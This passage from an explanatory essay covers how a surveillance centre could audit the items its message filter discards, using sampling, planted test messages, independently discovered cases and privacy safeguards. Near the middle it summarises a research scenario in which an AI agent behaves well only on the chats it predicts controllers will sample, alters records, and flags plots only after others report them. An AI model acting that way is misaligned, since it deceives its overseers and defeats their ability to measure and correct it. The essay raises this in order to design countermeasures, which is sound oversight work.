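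The centre could copy the blind review and the attention to what each miss contains, but not the sample sizes. A sample of 2,000 unflagged items would include a miss about once in 25 audits. The estimate would be zero misses in the other 24 audits and 500 a day in the one that found something, when the true number is 20. Legal review also has a customary sample of 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". That sample estimates elusion to within two percentage points, which for the centre would be about 20,000 unflagged items.

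*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately such samples can measure recall. It also objects to testing only the software, when parties may have used keywords to remove documents before running it. The chicken order has this gap. Its test covers only documents that remain after the keyword search, and it assumes that this collection has already been found adequate. An audit at the centre would have the same gap if it sampled only messages that the model had scored, leaving out those that the commercial-mail rule had already removed.

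### Sampling just below the threshold

If the bell curves are right, about 15 of the 20 missed items score between 2.33 and 3.37, just below the centre's threshold. About 9,600 of the day's items fall in this band, and auditors would need to read only about 1,750 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding a genuine one. That would take the team a little over four days instead of a year.

Auditing only the band takes less work, but it finds genuine items only if they scored nearly high enough to pass the filter. It would miss a new kind of plot, which might score no higher than a shopping list, and messages that the commercial-mail rule removes, which may have no score at all.

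Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a compromise in which auditors divide the unflagged items into groups, sample some groups more heavily, and calculate a limit on the misses in each. The sum of these limits is a valid limit on the total, wherever the misses are. But if auditors read 1,750 items from the band and 1,750 from the 990,000 below it, and found nothing genuine, they could say with 95 per cent confidence overall that there were no more than about 20 misses in the band and about 2,100 below it. The centre would learn a lot about its near misses from the extra sampling near the threshold, but almost nothing about the rest.

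### Planted items

Testing with planted items takes much less reading, because the testers already know which items the filter should flag. The centre could insert 100 old or invented plots at the start of the stream each week and count how many the filter flags. Auditors could then remove the test alerts before analysts spend time on them.

If the filter flagged 59 of the 100, the 95 per cent margin of error would be:

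1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 100) ≈ 0.096

The true detection rate for items like these would therefore be between about 49 and 69 per cent. Halving the margin of error would take about 400 planted items.

Where testers plant the items determines what a test measures. The fictitious weapons in airport X-rays test the person looking at the screen. To test the filter, the centre would have to plant its messages before the filter runs. If it also left the resulting alerts in the queue, it would test the filter and the analysts together. If the filter flags 59 per cent of the planted messages and analysts recognise 70 per cent of the genuine items they open, the centre would find about 41 of the 100 planted messages.

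The airport tests show how far to trust such scores. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. About 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, as long as the images were not too easy. Buser and colleagues recommend more if the result could affect someone's job. Screeners who did well on planted images also found more of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through in nearly 1,200 covert tests.

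But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would find 90 per cent of real weapons. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had come to recognise the images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six planted images looked artificial because the threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that this had a small effect, lowering the miss rate at one airport from 12.8 to 11.7 per cent.

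The test could overstate the filter's performance by much more than this if the centre planted old messages that it had used to train the model. Auditors should therefore keep a separate stock of test messages that the rule-setter has never seen.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items representative of those that screeners need to find, but even a well-kept stock contains only threats that someone has met or imagined. A fifth of the centre's genuine items might be of a new kind that the filter never flags. If it flagged 59 per cent of the others, it would flag only 47 per cent of all genuine items, but tests with planted items would still show 59 per cent. Testers can widen the range by rewording each message or adding misspellings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to calculate a guarantee for such variants,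 but it covers only the kinds of change the testers chose to make.

### Cases learned of by other means

Sometimes the centre will hear of a plot from an informant, an arrest or the attack itself. It can then check whether the filter processed the plotters' messages and what happened to those messages. These cases can reveal a kind of threat that nobody had thought to plant as a test.

Genuine items discovered independently of the filter can also be used to make a rough estimate of the total. Suppose the police learn of ten of the day's genuine items this way, and the filter flagged six of them. If those ten are typical, the filter flags about 60 per cent of genuine items, so the 30 it flagged that day imply a total of 30 × 10/6 = 50, and 20 misses. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a later catch.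 *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a related method to document review, and reports that in simulations it estimated well how many relevant documents reviewers had yet to find.

But the ten cases may not be typical. If the police and the filter both tend to catch careless plotters, the filter might have flagged nine of the ten, and the same calculation would give only three misses. The sample is also very small, so six out of ten is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent.

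*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) combines this check with sampling in a hypothetical case. An intelligence agency obtains legal access to the chat groups of terrorism suspects, and an AI agent reads them and flags any bomb plot to a human officer. The system also records the chats it does not flag. Human controllers sample both flagged and unflagged chats, and when they learn of a bomb threat from another source, they compare it with the agent's flags. If the agent is missing threats, they can change its instructions, add or remove search terms, or take it out of operation.

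Barrett and colleagues then apply a method from safety engineering that looks for ways controllers could lose control even though no component has broken. For example, controllers may miscalculate the error rate or depend on the agent so much that they tolerate its mistakes. Plotters may adopt new code words while an update waits for approval. Controllers may also make the agent worse by "correcting" it when it has stopped relying on their search terms because it has found better signs of a plot. To avoid that, auditors should count an unflagged chat as a miss only if it concerned a real threat, not just because it contained a listed word.

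In the most troubling scenario, the agent predicts which chats the controllers will sample and behaves well only in those. It might also alter the records. The case is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how likely this is, but the precautions take little effort. The centre could copy the raw stream before the filter processes it, then choose the sample using random numbers that the filter cannot access.

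The comparison with outside events needs a similar precaution. The agent in this case can read the news and other intelligence, so it might flag a plot only after someone else has discovered it. Controllers should count only flags that the agent raised before another source reported the threat.

### Searching for discarded evidence of innocence

None of these checks would have found the letting agent's message about the farm, because it was not a genuine item on its own and mattered only in combination with three messages about fertiliser. An auditor who came across it in a random sample would have seen an ordinary letter about a tenancy and moved on.

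Auditors have to start from the alerts to find such errors. If reviewers forward 60 alerts a day to the police, an auditor could pick ten at random and search the discarded mail for anything about the same person. At five minutes each, this would take 50 minutes a day. It would also intrude less than reading a random sample of the discarded mail, since the people concerned are already under investigation and may benefit from what the auditor finds.

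### Time, storage and privacy

How much the centre must store depends on how it checks the discarded items. For a random audit, it could keep a random one in 1,000 and delete the rest. Looking up a plot after an arrest, or searching for evidence of innocence, requires the centre to keep everything for a while. A log of identifiers and scores without the messages would take less space. It would show that the filter had passed over a plotter's message but not why, and it would still record who had contacted whom.

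Privacy is a stronger objection. A filter protects most people by ensuring that nobody reads their messages, and an audit removes that protection from some of them. A sample of 150,000 would contain about three genuine items, so auditors would read roughly 50,000 messages from uninvolved people for each miss they found. Analysts reviewing alerts read about 12 false alarms for each genuine item.

The NSA has carried out an audit on this scale. In May 2011, the US government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that one NSA programme was acquiring whole bundles of internet messages, some of them unrelated to any target. The NSA then had people review a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million "transactions" it had acquired in six months. According to page notes on the court's opinion in emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013), the sample implied that between 996 and 4,965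 of the 13.25 million were bundles containing purely domestic messages, which the programme was not supposed to collect. Even with a sample that large, the upper estimate was about five times the lower one. In October 2011 the court ruled the collection unconstitutional.

That audit looked for material the NSA should not have kept, while the centre would check for material it had wrongly discarded. But the audit shows that reading a sample of private messages can also serve privacy. In 2017, privacy groups cited it as a precedent when they pressed the director of national intelligence to estimate how many Americans the surveillance affected. emptywheel's *Privacy Community Lets Dan Coats Off Easy* (2017) objected that the audit had not produced a similar estimate, because the NSA had counted only certain domestic messages.

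The centre can reduce the intrusion by first using planted items and known cases, which don't require auditors to read strangers' mail at random. It could then add a small random sample with names removed. In the chicken case, the opposing side received copies only of relevant documents that were not legally privileged, and the centre's auditors could likewise pass on only genuine items. The only exception should probably be for immediate threats to life. If auditors could report every sign of tax fraud, the audit would become a general search of people's mail. The independent body that authorises the interception should approve these terms too.

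### Who runs the audit, and when to suspend the filter

Neither the rule-setter nor the supplier should run the audit, because each would be checking their own work. A few experienced analysts who report to both the director and the independent inspector could do it. The inspector should choose the random numbers for drawing the sample and decide what happens if the auditors and the director disagree about a result. Before anyone looks at the items, the auditors should write down the sample size and the result that would count as failure.

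Suspending a filter should usually mean returning to the last version that passed an audit, pausing the discarding rule at fault, stopping any automatic alerts to the police, and keeping all discarded items until someone has found the cause. The filter should rarely be switched off entirely, because even with a bad filter, reviewers find far more than they would by reading items at random.

The centre could suspend a version of the filter if any of the following happened:

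- The filter flags 45 or fewer of the week's 100 planted items. If its true detection rate were still 59 per cent, this would happen by chance about once in six years.
- Auditors find two genuine items within a year in a random sample of 20 a day. With 20 misses a day, the chance of that is about 1 per cent.
- A known case or a search for evidence of innocence shows that a discarding rule removed something that could have prevented an attack or a wrongful detention. One such case should be enough to pause that rule.
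- Nobody has completed an audit for a month, or the system has not kept the items that auditors need.

The first test would catch a collapse quickly but could be slow to detect a gradual decline. If the detection rate fell to 50 per cent, the filter would fail the test in only about 18 per cent of weeks, so the centre would typically take more than a month to notice. Auditors should also track the average over several months. The second test is even weaker, because misses would have to become many times more common before 20 readings a day were likely to reveal the increase.

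The misses that auditors found can no longer serve as a test once the rule-setter has changed the filter to catch them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari insist on a fresh sample after each redesign. The centre should also test the changed filter with new planted items before putting it back into service.
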